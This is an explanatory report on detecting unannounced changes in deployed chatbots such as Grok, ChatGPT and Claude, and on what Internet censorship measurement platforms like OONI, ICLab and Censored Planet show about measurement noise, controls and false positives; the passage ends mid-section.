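# Monitoring deployed AI models for silent changes in behaviour: what Internet censorship measurement can teach

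## What a silent change is and why outsiders struggle to see one

Companies such as OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI keep their large language models on their own servers. People reach a model through a chat product or an API, which lets one program send requests to another, and the company can change what runs behind either one at any time. A silent change is a change in a deployed model's behaviour that the provider does not announce to the people it affects. It may be a deliberate policy or a bug. Outsiders trying to detect one can usually see only their own requests and the answers they receive.

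Grok, the chatbot that Elon Musk's AI company xAI runs on the social network X, has given different answers to the question of whether the American left or the American right has been more violent since 2016. With its instructions of 16 May 2025, Grok would not answer "without neutral statistics", according to The Decoder's *New York Times says xAI systematically pushed Grok's answers*, a summary of tests by the newspaper's reporters. In June it told a user that right-wing violence had been "more frequent and deadly", as The Independent reported, and Musk promised a fix. With the instructions of early July, it answered that the left "has been associated with more violent incidents". Musk had made his promise in public, but the chatbot was still called Grok, so a person who asked in July and had not followed the dispute could not have learned from the name that the answer had changed.

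### Where behaviour can change

A user's message passes through several parts of a deployed system, and the provider can alter each of them separately.

The core of a model is its weights, the billions of numbers that training adjusts. Further training changes them, and so does quantisation, which stores them at lower precision to save money. Outsiders can inspect the weights only if the developer publishes them, and even then a company that serves the model to customers may be running an altered copy. A model's name doesn't always change when its weights do. A snapshot is a version with a fixed identifier, which the provider says it will not reassign to another version. An alias is a name that the provider can point to a different version at any time. Cen, Ilyas and colleagues (2025), in *Large-Scale, Longitudinal Study of Large Language Models During the 2024 US Election*, sent their questions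 to the alias "gpt-4o". Early in October 2024 OpenAI moved that alias from a version dated May to one dated August, but the name in the requests stayed the same.

A refusal here is a response that declines all or part of a request, in words or as an error code. Refusals can come from the model's weights. *Bilingual Bias in Large Language Models* (2026) notes that DeepSeek's R1 model evades politically charged questions and that this behaviour carries over to models distilled from it (trained on its outputs). A filter on DeepSeek's servers would not carry over to those models.

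The system prompt is the provider's standing instructions, placed before the user's text. The provider can rewrite it in minutes without retraining the model or changing its name. *Users accuse Elon Musk's Grok of a rightward tilt* (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2025) reported that in July 2025 xAI told Grok to assume that viewpoints from the media are biased. Outsiders can track such changes only where the provider discloses its prompts, and *We Need Ongoing Monitoring of AI and Political Information* (Metaxa and Engler, 2026), an article for the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, describes the industry's disclosure as inconsistent. The prompt can also differ between products. According to The Decoder, xAI sold businesses a version of Grok without the editorial instructions, and that version gave much more neutral answers to the same political questions. A monitor that used only the business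 version would have missed the shift on X. The changes a monitor can find therefore depend on its vantage point, meaning the place, network, account or product through which it measures.

Filters are separate programs that check the user's text before the model receives it, or the model's text before the user sees it. Ablove, Chandrashekaran and colleagues (2026), in *Characterizing the Implementation of Censorship Policies in Chinese LLM Services*, studied them in five Chinese chatbots in March 2025. They asked each service 80 sensitive questions in English, simplified Chinese and traditional Chinese, five times each, and decrypted the traffic between their own browser and the company's servers. When they asked Alibaba's chatbot Qwen who leads China, the server sent a full answer naming Xi Jinping, but the screen showed only a content warning. DeepSeek's input filter showed no warning, so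 users could not tell its blocks from the model's own refusals. The researchers could tell them apart because the services leaked signals to the browser. If a provider filters entirely on its own servers, outsiders see only the final refusal, and the model's name is the same with or without the filter.

A router picks the model that answers. OpenAI's *Keeping users safe in the age of AI* (2025) describes one that sends sensitive parts of a conversation, such as signs of acute distress, to a different model from the one the user selected. The switch can happen for a single message, so the model name on the screen can be wrong for that message. ChatGPT names the active model "when asked", according to a company statement that Willison (2025) reproduces, but The Decoder pointed out that it does not notify the user unprompted.

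Disclosure of routing can also improve. According to a statement in the forum thread *Introducing GPT-5.3-Codex*, OpenAI diverted some users of its coding tool Codex to a less capable model after its systems flagged possible cyber misuse, and was still only planning to notify them. By April 2026, the tool displayed a notice and the response logs included the substitute model's name, according to Vaughan (2026), in *Codex CLI Cyber Safety*.

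The last thing that can change is the software and hardware that run the model, including the chips, the compiler and the code that spreads requests over machines. None of this appears in a model's name, and even the provider may be slow to notice a fault. In August and September 2025, three infrastructure bugs degraded some of Anthropic's Claude models. One bug affected 16% of requests to Claude Sonnet 4 in the worst hour, according to InfoQ's *Anthropic Reveals Three Infrastructure Bugs behind Claude Performance Issues* (2025). The first bug began on 5 August, and Anthropic opened an incident about a month later. In its notice, *Model output quality* (2025), Anthropic thanked users whose reports had helped to isolate the faults.

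### Why identical requests get different answers

Comparing an answer from May with one from July is not enough to show whether a model has changed, because a model does not always answer the same request in the same way. This variation has two separate causes.

The deliberate one lies in how a model writes. It produces text in tokens, which are words or pieces of words. At each step it computes a score $z_i$ for every token $i$ in its vocabulary, and the software turns the scores into probabilities:

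$$P(i,T)=\frac{e^{z_i/T}}{\sum_j e^{z_j/T}}$$

$T$ is the temperature, a setting that controls how random the choice of token is. The software draws one token according to these probabilities, appends it to the text and repeats the step. Suppose a sensitive question has only two possible first tokens: "Since", which has a score of 2 and begins an answer, and "Sorry", which has a score of 1 and begins a refusal. At $T=1$ their probabilities are 73% and 27%. At $T=0.5$ they are 88% and 12%, and as $T$ approaches 0 the probability of "Since" approaches 100%. Someone who asks this question at $T=1$ once in May and once in July has a probability of $2 \times 0.73 \times 0.27$, or about 39%, of getting one answer and one refusal, although the model has not changed.

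Setting the temperature to 0 removes the random draw, but answers still vary because computers round numbers, which makes the result of a sum depend on its order. For example, $(0.1+10^{20})-10^{20}$ comes out as 0, while $0.1+(10^{20}-10^{20})$ gives 0.1 (*Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference*, a forum summary of work by the AI company Thinking Machines Lab). Servers process requests from many users together in batches, and the size of the batch affects the order of the sums. Willison (2025) quotes the lab's conclusion that nearly all such services are nondeterministic mainly because load, and with it batch size, varies. An answer can thus depend on how many other people are using the service at that moment. Most of the resulting shifts in score are too small to matter, but when two tokens are almost tied, a tiny shift can change which one the model picks, and the rest of the answer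 follows from that choice. In the lab's test, 1,000 identical runs gave 80 different outputs, according to Morph's *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* (2026).

Chauvin, Le Merrer and colleagues (2025) measured this noise in *Log Probability Tracking of LLM APIs*. Over two weeks, they sent the single letter "x" to OpenAI's GPT-4.1 and recorded the logarithms of the probabilities it gave to possible next tokens, known as log probabilities. Each value varied around a steady average. Requests may also run on different chips, which adds to the variation.

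Filters add randomness of their own. In the study of Chinese chatbots, the input filters of four services blocked the same questions on all five runs. The output filters, which react to whatever the model happened to write, blocked 349 questions at least once but only 29 of them on all five runs.

A single answer, changed or unchanged, therefore proves very little. Metaxa and Engler advise asking each question fifteen to twenty-five times, but even that can miss a large change in the answers to a single question. If a model refuses a prompt 27% of the time and a monitor sends the prompt 20 times in each of two months, the two measured refusal rates must differ by about 28 percentage points before the difference is statistically significant at the usual 95% level. To detect smaller changes, a monitor has to pool many prompts or repeat each one far more often.

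### Three questions that need different evidence

People who suspect a silent change tend to ask three questions together: whether anything changed, what changed in behaviour, and whether someone decided to make the change. Evidence that answers one may leave the others open.

Chauvin and colleagues studied the first. They monitored 189 endpoints every hour for more than four months. An endpoint is one address for requests to one named model at one provider. They found 37 suspected changes, 34 of them in models whose weights are public. Their method cannot distinguish a new model from a new server, or show how the answers differ. One of the 37 was probably a superficial change in how the service turned tokens into text, since the token probabilities had stayed the same. The researchers also wrote to some of the providers about earlier suspected changes. xAI and Fireworks did not reply, and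 Lambda and Nebius said they could not share details.

The second question requires the text of the answers. Cen and colleagues put more than 12,000 election queries to twelve models almost every day from July to November 2024, at a cost of about $33,000. They included questions whose answers should not depend on campaign news, such as the date of the election, so that a shift in those answers would suggest a change in the system rather than in the world. On 24 September, a dated snapshot of Claude 3.5 Sonnet, queried without internet access, declined to predict the vote by income group. The next day it declined again but added that poorer voters "may lean more Democratic". Small shifts like this one persisted across many questions, and the researchers found no clear cause for them.

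Their data also show how researchers can mistake effects of their own methods for changes in a model. On 3 September, several Claude and GPT models shifted together. It would be an odd coincidence for two rival companies to change their models on the same day. The study's Perplexity model moved to another version on that date, which probably meant the researchers had edited their querying code. A side effect of such an edit is at least as plausible as two silent updates. A later shift in their internet-connected version of GPT-4o coincided with a rise in incomplete answers, and the researchers had cut off responses after 128 tokens.

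Of the three, outsiders find it hardest to establish whether someone decided to make a change, because a policy and an accident can produce the same answers. Grok's turn in July followed instructions that xAI had written, so it clearly resulted from a decision. Anthropic attributed the Claude faults of 2025 to "infrastructure bugs alone", and outsiders had little evidence beyond the company's word. Metaxa and Engler, whose project AI Watchman measures refusals every week, say the jumps they have recorded may indicate company policy but cannot prove it.

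### Answers that nobody recorded

Metaxa and Engler argue for continuous monitoring because language models have four properties, which they abbreviate as DEEP. Models are *dynamic* because their answers vary by chance, they draw on web pages that change, and providers adjust them between announced updates. They are *ephemeral*, since an AI summary above Google's search results disappears when the user closes the page. They are *embedded* in larger systems of filters and other software, so two services that advertise the same model may behave differently. They are also increasingly *personalised*. OpenAI gave ChatGPT a memory in 2024 and its competitors followed, so what a user said months ago can affect today's answer.

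The second property matters most to the argument. Suppose a voter asks ChatGPT whether they are eligible to vote in their state's primary election. A scholar can later find out what the chatbot was telling voters that week only if somebody asked at the time and kept the reply. The Grok tests are a partial exception. The reporters recreated old behaviour by taking prompts xAI had used months before and giving them to a model the company still offered. That works for changes in the prompt, as long as someone has saved the old prompts and the provider still serves the old weights.

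Users who have no record of a model's past behaviour are in a weak position even when they are right that it has changed. In the spring of 2026, customers of Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool, complained that its work had got worse, and some said they felt "gaslit" by the company's response (Fortune, 2026). Anthropic eventually published an account of the problems, but until then the customers had impressions and no baseline, which is a record of normal behaviour to compare later measurements against.

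Personalisation is harder for monitors to deal with because it conflicts with the way they usually work. Cen and colleagues sent their questions through APIs because the chatbots limited the number of questions, and keeping earlier conversations from affecting the answers would have meant opening new accounts every day. They knew that most people use chatbots, which often behave differently from APIs, so this kind of monitoring keeps a good record of answers that few voters see.

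### The comparison with Internet censorship

Researchers who measure Internet censorship have worked on a similar problem for two decades. Governments that block websites seldom publish their lists and may revise them at any time, so researchers request the same sites repeatedly from many networks and try to tell blocking from ordinary faults, much as someone monitoring a model must tell a new policy from noise. The two fields already overlap. The study of Chinese chatbot filters came out of Censored Planet, a censorship-measurement lab at the University of Michigan, as the slides by Ablove and colleagues show. The comparison is limited, however, because a censorship researcher can fetch the blocked page from a country that does not block it and use that as a control measurement, while a closed model often has no unchanged copy to test. The nearest substitute is the same model's output from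 last month.

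## OONI: volunteer measurements and the step from anomaly to confirmed block

The Open Observatory of Network Interference (OONI) is a nonprofit that measures Internet censorship through volunteers who install its free app, OONI Probe. The app tries to open a series of websites over whatever network the volunteer's phone or computer is using. OONI publishes the results as open data almost immediately. According to its 2026 overview, *Measuring Internet Censorship*, volunteers have contributed more than 3 billion measurements since 2012, from 30,000 networks in 245 countries and territories.

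Coverage is uneven because volunteers decide when and where to run the app. It tends to jump when a new block begins, probably because people who have just lost access to a site are more eager to test it. Testing can be dangerous, for example during protests, so the app uses a quiz to obtain each volunteer's informed consent.

### One website test, step by step

Opening a website takes several steps, and a censor can interfere with any of them. OONI's website test, Web Connectivity, performs these steps one at a time and records the result of each.

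The app first looks up the site's address using the Domain Name System (DNS), which translates names such as twitter.com into the numerical IP addresses computers use to find one another. It sends the name to a resolver, a server that does this translation and usually belongs to the volunteer's Internet provider. In OONI's example, a test from Mexico on 19 March 2023, the resolver returned four addresses for twitter.com, all of them Twitter's own. A censoring provider can set its resolver to return a false address or an error instead. The app also records which resolver answered, because it may not be local. One volunteer's test in Australia showed the BBC as blocked, but the device was using a Russian resolver.

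Next, the app tries to connect to each address. If it can't, the provider may be discarding traffic to those addresses, which also cuts off any other sites hosted there. For an encrypted site, the app and the server then set up encryption through the TLS handshake. The app's first message contains the site's name unencrypted, so filtering equipment can read it and break the connection. This appears to have happened to the website of the German broadcaster Deutsche Welle in Pakistan on 13 February 2023. The app found the right address and connected to it, but the connection was reset straight after the first message. If all these steps succeed, the app requests the page and stores the response.

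A server on an uncensored network tries the same site as a control. OONI's *Web Connectivity* gives the rules for comparing the two results. If the IP addresses they get for the site do not match, the result is a DNS anomaly. If the control could connect but the volunteer's device could not, it is a TCP/IP anomaly. The page counts as anomalous if the request failed only on the volunteer's network, or if the two requests returned different status codes. It also counts if the page's length (by more than a set percentage), header names and title all differ. A news site that added a longer article after the control fetched it would not trigger this last rule, because the title would still match.

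OONI labels a result "OK" if it agrees with its control and "anomaly" if it differs. If the difference matches a known sign of blocking, OONI labels the result "confirmed". A fourth label, "failed", covers tests that did not run as expected, usually because of a bug but occasionally because of censorship.

### Why most blocking stays an anomaly

An anomaly means only that the volunteer's result differed from the control's, which often happens for reasons other than blocking. The volunteer's connection may be unstable, or the website's server may be overloaded. Large sites keep copies of their pages around the world and direct each visitor to the nearest one, so the volunteer and the control can receive different IP addresses that are both correct. Some sites also show different pages in different countries.

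The control can also be faulty. *Exploring the Design Space of Longitudinal Censorship Measurement Platforms* (Razaghpanah, Li and colleagues, 2016) pointed out that many of OONI's controls at the time went through the anonymity network Tor, and that numerous websites refuse Tor users or show them different content. OONI has since moved to its own control servers, but some controls are still missing. According to OONI's *Ontology*, the developers' documentation of the current analysis software, a control server provides no control for a site in any hour when it did not look that site up. The DNS rules cannot yet distinguish a missing control from one that disagrees.

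OONI therefore advises researchers to look at many measurements together. Blocking is likely if a site fails in the same way every time someone tests it on a given network, while a single failure among many successes is probably a false positive. OONI does not say how many measurements are enough, because that depends on the sites and networks involved.

OONI confirms blocks automatically using fingerprints, which are recorded features of known blocking that a person has reviewed. Most come from block pages, the notices that some providers show in place of a forbidden site. On 4 March 2022, the Russian provider Rostelecom redirected a request for BBC News to its own warning page. Other fingerprints are IP addresses. When a volunteer in Iran tested Instagram in March 2023, the resolver returned 10.10.34.35, a private address that hosts the Iranian block page and cannot belong to Instagram.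 A match is strong evidence of blocking because an ordinary fault does not lead to a block page.

The rule works only when the censor is open about blocking. Niaki, Cho and colleagues (2019), in *ICLab*, distinguish overt censorship, which shows the user a block page, from covert censorship, which imitates a network fault. They cite Yemen, where censors overtly blocked pornography and covertly blocked political content that was legal but disfavoured. A count of confirmed blocks there would miss the political blocking. The rule also skews comparisons between countries, because a government that orders providers to display a legal notice will look more censorious than one that quietly breaks connections.

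This bias is probably growing. OONI reports that block pages have become less common as websites adopt encryption. It also reports that governments increasingly interfere with the TLS handshake, which leaves the user with a generic connection error. Some governments slow a service down instead of cutting it off. The number of confirmed blocks could therefore fall while censorship increases.

The rule misses even an overt censor if nobody has recorded its block page. Niaki and colleagues ran ICLab, a separate measurement platform based at American universities, and looked for unknown block pages by grouping suspicious responses with the same page structure or similar wording. One Indian provider's notice referred to "a court of competent jurisdiction" and another's to the "Hon'ble Court". A person can see that these are versions of the same notice, but a pattern matching the exact text of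 one would miss the other. The researchers found 48 new block pages in 13 countries. They also had to correct some of their patterns, which had matched news articles quoting a block page.

Estimates of how many anomalies are false depend heavily on who is judging. Niaki and colleagues ran their own block-page detector on 12,506 distinct anomalous page responses that OONI's volunteers had reported in August and September 2018. It recognised 3,201, so they gave OONI a false-positive rate of 74.4%. But that calculation counts every response without a recognised block page as a false positive. The most common of these was an empty page, which the researchers say can result from censorship as well as from ordinary faults. The true rate was probably lower, but still too high for anomalies to be counted as blocks.

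### Who chooses the sites, and how the lists age

OONI can't test the whole web, so most of its measurements are of addresses on test lists hosted by the Citizen Lab, a research group at the University of Toronto. Volunteers test a global list and a list for the country they are in. According to OONI's *Test Lists*, a list usually has no more than 1,000 addresses, because some volunteers have slow connections, and draws them from 30 categories such as news, religion and gambling. Anyone can propose a change. The Citizen Lab, OONI, Censored Planet and the research group Netalitica review the proposals, according to OONI's *User Guide* to its list editor.

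Most sites on a list are not blocked when someone adds them. The curators want to detect when a government blocks something new, so they have to guess in advance what it might be. If they listed only sites that were already blocked, they could see that old blocks persist but would miss new ones.

Guesses about which sites to test affect the findings. Niaki and colleagues found that pornography was the most censored category in Saudi Arabia when they tested globally sensitive sites, but news was the most censored when they used the list of locally sensitive sites. Both results are correct, but a report based on only one list would give a misleading picture of what the Saudi government is worried about.

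Test lists also go out of date. Netalitica, which cleans many of them, presented *Test Lists for Measuring Internet Censorship* at a workshop in 2020. It reported correction rates of 90% for Saudi Arabia's list, 87% for China's and 61% for Russia's. Domains had expired, and some sites had moved or changed their subject. Netalitica deletes a dead site unless it is still blocked. Some dead sites remain blocked because censors don't always update their own lists either. In March 2023, a test from India still met a block page for paktimes.com, although the domain was for sale.

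*Automatic Generation of Web Censorship Probe Lists* (Tang, Alvarez and colleagues, 2024) measured the decay on a larger scale. The researchers combined the Citizen Lab's lists with older lists, many of them leaked government blocklists, and found that only 36.66% of the 139,957 addresses still led to a page with usable text. This figure overstates the decay of the Citizen Lab's own lists, because most of the addresses came from lists that nobody had maintained for years. The researchers then extracted topics from the surviving pages, expanded them with a language model and Google Trends, and used search engines to find similar pages. They tested these pages from eleven locations and found more than 1,400 apparently blocked domains that were not in their starting lists, over 1,000 of them in China. OONI, ICLab and Censored Planet all rely on the Citizen Lab's lists, so they can all miss the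 same sites even when their results for a country agree completely.

*Topics of Controversy* (Weinberg, Sharif and colleagues, 2017) explains how an old test list can understate or overstate censorship. China's censors add sites within hours of their becoming newsworthy and drop them when attention fades, so an old list misses current blocks and makes the censorship look weaker than it is. In Pakistan, the authorities blocked many pornographic sites but did not update their blocklist when users moved to others, so an old list would contain the abandoned sites and make the censorship look more effective than it is. The same study found that pages on controversial topics disappear sooner than other pages, which means that the most useful entries on a test list also need replacing most often.

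Changing the test list can also produce a trend where there was none. The censorship ICLab measured in several countries fell sharply in February 2017 because its test list had changed, not because censorship had eased. The list included the world's 500 most popular websites, and the ranking had changed that month.

### Volunteers compared with VPN servers

ICLab, by contrast, mostly rented its vantage points from commercial VPN services, which relay a customer's traffic through servers in other countries. Of its 281 vantage points, 264 were VPN servers and 17 were devices that volunteers hosted. Between January 2017 and September 2018, Niaki and colleagues collected 53,906,532 measurements of 45,565 web addresses in 62 countries, and found 3,602 addresses blocked across 60 of those countries.

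The main advantage was control, because a central server assigned each vantage point its tests, and each one worked through its whole list at least once every three days. ICLab also kept recordings of all the network traffic, so its researchers could apply new detection methods to old data. In 2016, by contrast, OONI's volunteers had to update their software before they could run a new kind of test. The regular schedule let ICLab follow changes in policy. In India, the share of tested sites that were blocked fell from 2% to 0.8% at the start of 2018, after the telecommunications regulator endorsed net neutrality and most providers suspended their filters. The share rose again to about 1.5% over the following months. Occasional tests by volunteers could easily have missed the dip.

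Rented vantage points were still unreliable. ICLab lost a year of data from several countries when one VPN company changed its configuration without notice, and it lost access to Iran in May 2017 because of a change in sanctions. Some websites, such as the games platform Roblox, also block VPN users, which can look like censorship.

A more serious problem is that VPN servers are in data centres, where providers may filter less than they do on home connections. Razaghpanah and colleagues, who included members of both teams, compared the platforms over 100 days in 2016. ICLab covered 151 countries to OONI's 46, but averaged 1.46 networks per country to OONI's 3.15. Both found the most censorship in Iran, Saudi Arabia and India. Their figures were similar in Iran, but ICLab found much less censorship than OONI in the other two countries. It detected block pages and broken connections there,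 but not the many DNS anomalies and incomplete connections that OONI recorded. Razaghpanah and colleagues attribute the gap to covert censorship by providers on residential networks, which most OONI volunteers used.

That explanation is plausible, but the extra signals in OONI's data were anomalies, which are often false positives. Niaki and colleagues cite a later study by Yadav and colleagues that reported a false-positive rate of 80% for OONI in India. The ICLab team also saw identical block pages from VPN servers and volunteers' devices in countries where it had both, and concluded that data centres and homes there faced similar policies. But comparing block pages can't detect covert blocking, so the 2016 explanation could still be right. Niaki and colleagues describe their VPN results as a lower bound on the censorship that people experience.

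Volunteer measurements can mislead in the opposite direction. ICLab consistently found about 0.4% of sites blocked in Kenya, except in March 2017, when the figure rose to 10%. That month, the volunteer's device was connected to a network with an unusually strict commercial filter. If a country has only one vantage point, a change in that vantage point's network looks like a change in national policy.

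### Checking OONI's anomalies from outside

If anomalies are unreliable and confirmed blocks are too few, one solution is to retest the anomalies with another method. Riedler, Ververis and Bajpai tried this in *The WorldWideBlock Toolkit* (2026), using OONI's website data from September 2024 to February 2025. The data contained more than 20 million records, which they call anomalies in the abstract and measurements in the results.

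In the raw data, France and Brazil were among the three countries with the most anomalies, while Kazakhstan, which the advocacy group Freedom House rates as "not free", came 25th. Countries with many volunteers produce many anomalies. Parental controls on a home router can cause an anomaly, as can a website that refuses visitors from certain countries, and neither is censorship by an Internet provider.

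To find blocks imposed by providers, the researchers sent requests from their own machine to ordinary servers inside the networks the volunteers had used. Each request contained the name of a suspect site. The server didn't host that site, but any filtering equipment on the way could read the name and react. The researchers compared the response with the response to a harmless name. They counted a site as blocked if the volunteer's test and the remote test both pointed to interference on the same network. They made about 486 million of these measurements.

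For DNS anomalies, the researchers tried to query the volunteers' resolvers again, but only 1,112 of 32,217 could be reached from outside. Of the 41,508 pairs of site and resolver that could be retested, only 5,381 (13%) showed censorship. This does not mean that 87% of OONI's DNS anomalies are false, because some blocks may have ended before the retest, and resolvers that answer queries from strangers abroad are not typical. Where retesting was impossible, the researchers had to rely on the DNS answers that OONI had already recorded, so in most of these cases they were reinterpreting OONI's evidence rather than checking it independently.

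After the filtering, Iran, China and Russia topped the ranking and France dropped to 13th. The United States was still in the top ten, which Riedler and colleagues take as a sign that false positives remain. They judged the improvement mainly by how well the ranking fitted Freedom House's scores. That is a fairly weak test, because a method could move France down the list without being right about whether any particular website was blocked.

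The remote tests also produced errors. Known patterns confirmed only 58% of the apparent block pages on ordinary web servers, partly because some companies' servers sat behind corporate filters. Russia's national block page also appeared in tests of 3,695 domains in Kyrgyzstan, probably because some of that country's traffic passes through Russia. A block observed in one country may therefore come from another country's censor.

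The study also collected 40 blocklists published by governments and providers, most of them European and many concerned with gambling. Greece's published lists had grown from about 2,800 entries in 2020 to nearly 10,000. The researchers compared such lists with the blocking they had measured and concluded that their results did not capture its full extent, which is unsurprising because a typical test list has room for only 1,000 sites.

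### How OONI now scores results and names what it measures

OONI has been rebuilding its analysis to deal with some of these problems. The new software stores the verdict of the volunteer's app but also calculates its own, so that OONI can correct old results when its methods improve. It replaces the single anomaly flag with three scores for each step of a test, for "blocked", "down" and "ok". If a connection fails and there is no control to compare it with, it scores 0.5 for blocked and 0.5 for down. OONI warns that these scores are not probabilities and that its developers set them by hand. The weakest rule gives a blocked score of 0.75 to any DNS answer that matches nothing in the control, and the developers suspect that this rule causes most of the false positives. They also plan to replace weak claims of blocking with a label for insufficient data, because "readers keep labels and discard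 qualifiers".

Some false alarms come from the measuring software. When the messaging service Signal replaced the root certificate that its apps use to verify its servers, older versions of OONI Probe still had the previous one. They reported Signal's valid certificates as invalid, and the analysis scored this as 0.9 for blocked. The control could not expose the app's error because the control server connected normally. OONI now checks what such failures have in common. The app is at fault if they occur on dozens of unrelated networks but only in old versions of the app, while the network is the likely cause if they occur in every version but on only one network.

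Since anyone can submit measurements, some may also be forged. If analysts check only whether any blocking occurred during a week, one forged result is enough to make a site appear blocked somewhere in a country for that whole week. OONI's *Year in Review* for 2025 describes the anonymous credentials OONI has developed, which verify how long a volunteer's app has taken part without revealing who the volunteer is. The plan is to make headline claims only when several established volunteers' results agree.

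The documentation also addresses a problem specific to long-running measurement, which is how to identify the same target from one month to the next. OONI runs a changepoint detector, a program that checks a series of results for a lasting shift. Large services change their IP addresses regularly. If OONI kept one series per address, each change would end one series and start another, and in the data this would look exactly like a blocking event. OONI therefore requires the name of a target to be "a stable name, never an address". Websites are identified by their domain, and Signal's chat service is always "signal/chat", although its server has had two different hostnames. The software still stores the address with each measurement so that an analyst can look it up.

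A series can show false shifts even when the target has a stable name. OONI currently groups its series by the volunteer's network, but people on one network may use different resolvers, and perhaps only one of those censors. The series then flips between blocked and unblocked depending on who runs the app, so the developers intend to group DNS results by both network and resolver. The scoring can also cause a false shift, because it checks every address that a resolver returns and keeps the highest score for blocking. If a website starts to return more addresses, at least one is more likely to fail to match the control, and the score can rise without any change in censorship.

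## Censored Planet: continuous remote probing and automatic event detection

OONI cannot decide when its volunteers run a test, so its record of one site on one network is full of gaps. Censored Planet, which the University of Michigan lab of the same name launched in August 2018, works without volunteers. Its machines send requests to servers already running inside a country, and the replies indicate whether something on the way interfered. *Censored Planet* (Sundara Raman, Shenoy and colleagues, 2020) reports more than 21.8 billion measurements from the first 20 months. Each week the platform tested about 2,000 websites from more than 95,000 vantage points in 221 countries and territories.

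### Testing a country's networks from outside

Satellite, the platform's DNS test, uses resolvers that accept queries from anyone. It might query a resolver in Iran for the address of a news site, and send the same query to trusted resolvers elsewhere as a control. It then compares the answers on several points, such as the address, the network that owns it and the content of the page there. If nothing matches, Satellite counts the answer as manipulated.

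Hyperquack tests for web filtering by sending an ordinary web server a request that names a site it does not host. Requests with made-up names show how the server usually replies, typically with a "not found" error. If a request with a sensitive name instead leads to a broken connection, a timeout or a block page, a filter along the route has probably reacted to the name. Riedler and colleagues later used the same technique to retest OONI's anomalies.

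Two smaller tests cover cases the others miss. Quack uses servers that run Echo, an old protocol that sends back whatever it receives, and checks whether a sensitive name returns intact. Augur tests whether a site's IP address is reachable from a distant router. It sends the site a connection request with the router's address forged as the sender. The site replies to the router, which sends a packet rejecting the unexpected reply. Some routers number their packets in sequence, so Augur can use the count to tell whether the site's reply arrived.

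These methods spare volunteers the risk of testing forbidden sites. The researchers choose servers that belong to organisations and Internet providers, whose administrators face less risk than someone at home. They can also test the same networks repeatedly. In the month they compared, Censored Planet kept a median of 96% of a country's networks from one week to the next, compared with 64% for ICLab and 36% for OONI.

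Remote probing is less realistic than measuring from users' own connections. A request that enters a country from abroad may not pass the same filters as one that leaves someone's home, and Hyperquack can miss a filter that works in only one direction. Many of the servers also belong to companies, schools or hospitals with their own filters. Tsai, Sundara Raman and colleagues found in *Modeling and Detecting Internet Censorship Events* that Edith Cowan University in Australia blocked several tools for evading censorship. A national average makes this campus rule look like Australian censorship.

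The measurements are also not perfectly continuous. Tsai and colleagues report that in January 2022, on average, only 71% of the servers available for the HTTPS test in either of two weekly lists appeared in both. The list of websites to test changed too, mainly because part of it came from a ranking of popular websites.

### From a weekly percentage to an alert

The basic measure is the percentage of tested sites that a vantage point finds blocked in a week. One company's strict filter can distort a plain national average, so Sundara Raman and colleagues weighted each network to bring its results as close as possible to that average. Suppose a country has two networks with one vantage point each, and one network always blocks 1% of sites while the other always blocks 9%. The plain average is 5%. The weights are 5 and 5/9, which give a weighted average of 1.8%. This figure is sensible if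 the 9% comes from a bank's filter, but far too low to reflect what people experience if it comes from the country's largest Internet provider.

To find sudden changes, the researchers calculated how much each vantage point's percentage had changed since the previous week, and averaged these changes by country. Adding or removing a server therefore does not by itself shift the series. They then compared four detection methods and preferred one based on bitmaps. It replaces each value with one of four symbols and counts the patterns of symbols in two short windows, one just before a given date and one just after. The counts for each window fill a small grid, the bitmap. The anomaly score is the sum of the squared differences between grids $A$ and $B$:

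$$D(A,B)=\sum_{p,q}(A_{pq}-B_{pq})^2$$

A sudden jump in blocking gives a high score, but a slow rise may not. For slow changes they used the Mann-Kendall trend test, which compares every value in a series with every later one:

$$S=\sum_{i<j}\operatorname{sign}(x_j-x_i)$$

In the series 1, 3, 2, 4, five of the six pairs rise and one falls, so $S=4$. Without a trend, rises and falls tend to cancel out. The test uses only the direction of each difference, so a single extreme week cannot dominate the result.

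The researchers tried the bitmap method on ten events they had already identified by hand in the same data. With the alert threshold at 3.0, it found eight of them but also flagged 8.9% of all data points. Raising the threshold to 3.1 cut the flagged share to 4.8% but missed one more event. With around a million data points, either setting produces tens of thousands of alerts, which is far too many to investigate.

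### The fifteen events of 2018 to 2020

Censored Planet's software initially marked about 1.5 billion results as blocked. The researchers grouped similar response pages and labelled each group by hand as a block page or a harmless error, which removed about 500 million false positives. They called the rest "confirmed", including connection resets and timeouts where the control measurements had succeeded. OONI uses the word more strictly, only for results that match a known fingerprint.

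Sundara Raman and colleagues reported 15 censorship events from these results. Others had already reported five of them, but the platform added detail. For example, Sri Lanka's government blocked social media after the Easter bombings of April 2019. Earlier reports named seven blocked sites, while Censored Planet found 22. It also recorded a second peak in blocking in the week of 12 May, although most reports said the ban had ended by 1 May.

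The other ten events were new, and OONI's data showed no rise in blocking for most of them, mainly because volunteers had tested too little. In Cameroon, where Censored Planet detected blocking of gambling sites in November 2018, OONI had only 46 successful measurements for the surrounding month. In Sudan, volunteers had tested facebook.com only on 8 April 2019, but Censored Planet dated the blocking of social media to 11 April. OONI's data therefore provides no independent evidence for or against these events.

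Some need that support. The researchers started with a list of political events and looked for matching anomalies. Only four of the 15 events came purely from the detector's highest scores, and the researchers list the cause of all four as unknown. Four of the ten new events also depend entirely on DNS measurements, which now look less reliable. One was in Norway, where the dating site match.com was among the sites that seemed most often blocked. *Advancing the Art of Censorship Data Analysis* (Sundara Raman, Virkud and colleagues, 2023) later pointed out that match.com sends visitors to different sites in different countries. The British version has a different address, network and content, so comparing those would wrongly suggest manipulation. Norwegian providers do block some gambling and pornography sites, so part of the event may be real.

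In Japan, 47 of 51 networks appeared to block news sites such as washingtonpost.com during the June 2019 G20 summit. The researchers took this as evidence of a nationwide policy, but a change at the websites' own hosting companies would also have affected nearly every network at once.

*I Can Show You the World (of Censorship)*, by Crowder, Olszewski and colleagues, reports that Censored Planet has since deprecated all Satellite data from before July 2022, along with the method used to label them. This weakens the 2020 study's best-known trend, that censorship was increasing in more than 100 countries. DNS blocking, which Satellite measures, appeared to rise in 123 countries and fall in 24. Blocking of unencrypted web traffic appeared to rise in 41 countries and fall in 41, while blocking of encrypted traffic appeared to rise in 61 and fall in 46.

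### CenDTect: grouping sites that a censor blocks together

A high anomaly score indicates that something changed in a country, but not which sites or networks were involved. Tsai and colleagues built CenDTect, presented in 2024, to identify them. It relies on the observation that censors usually block several sites at once.

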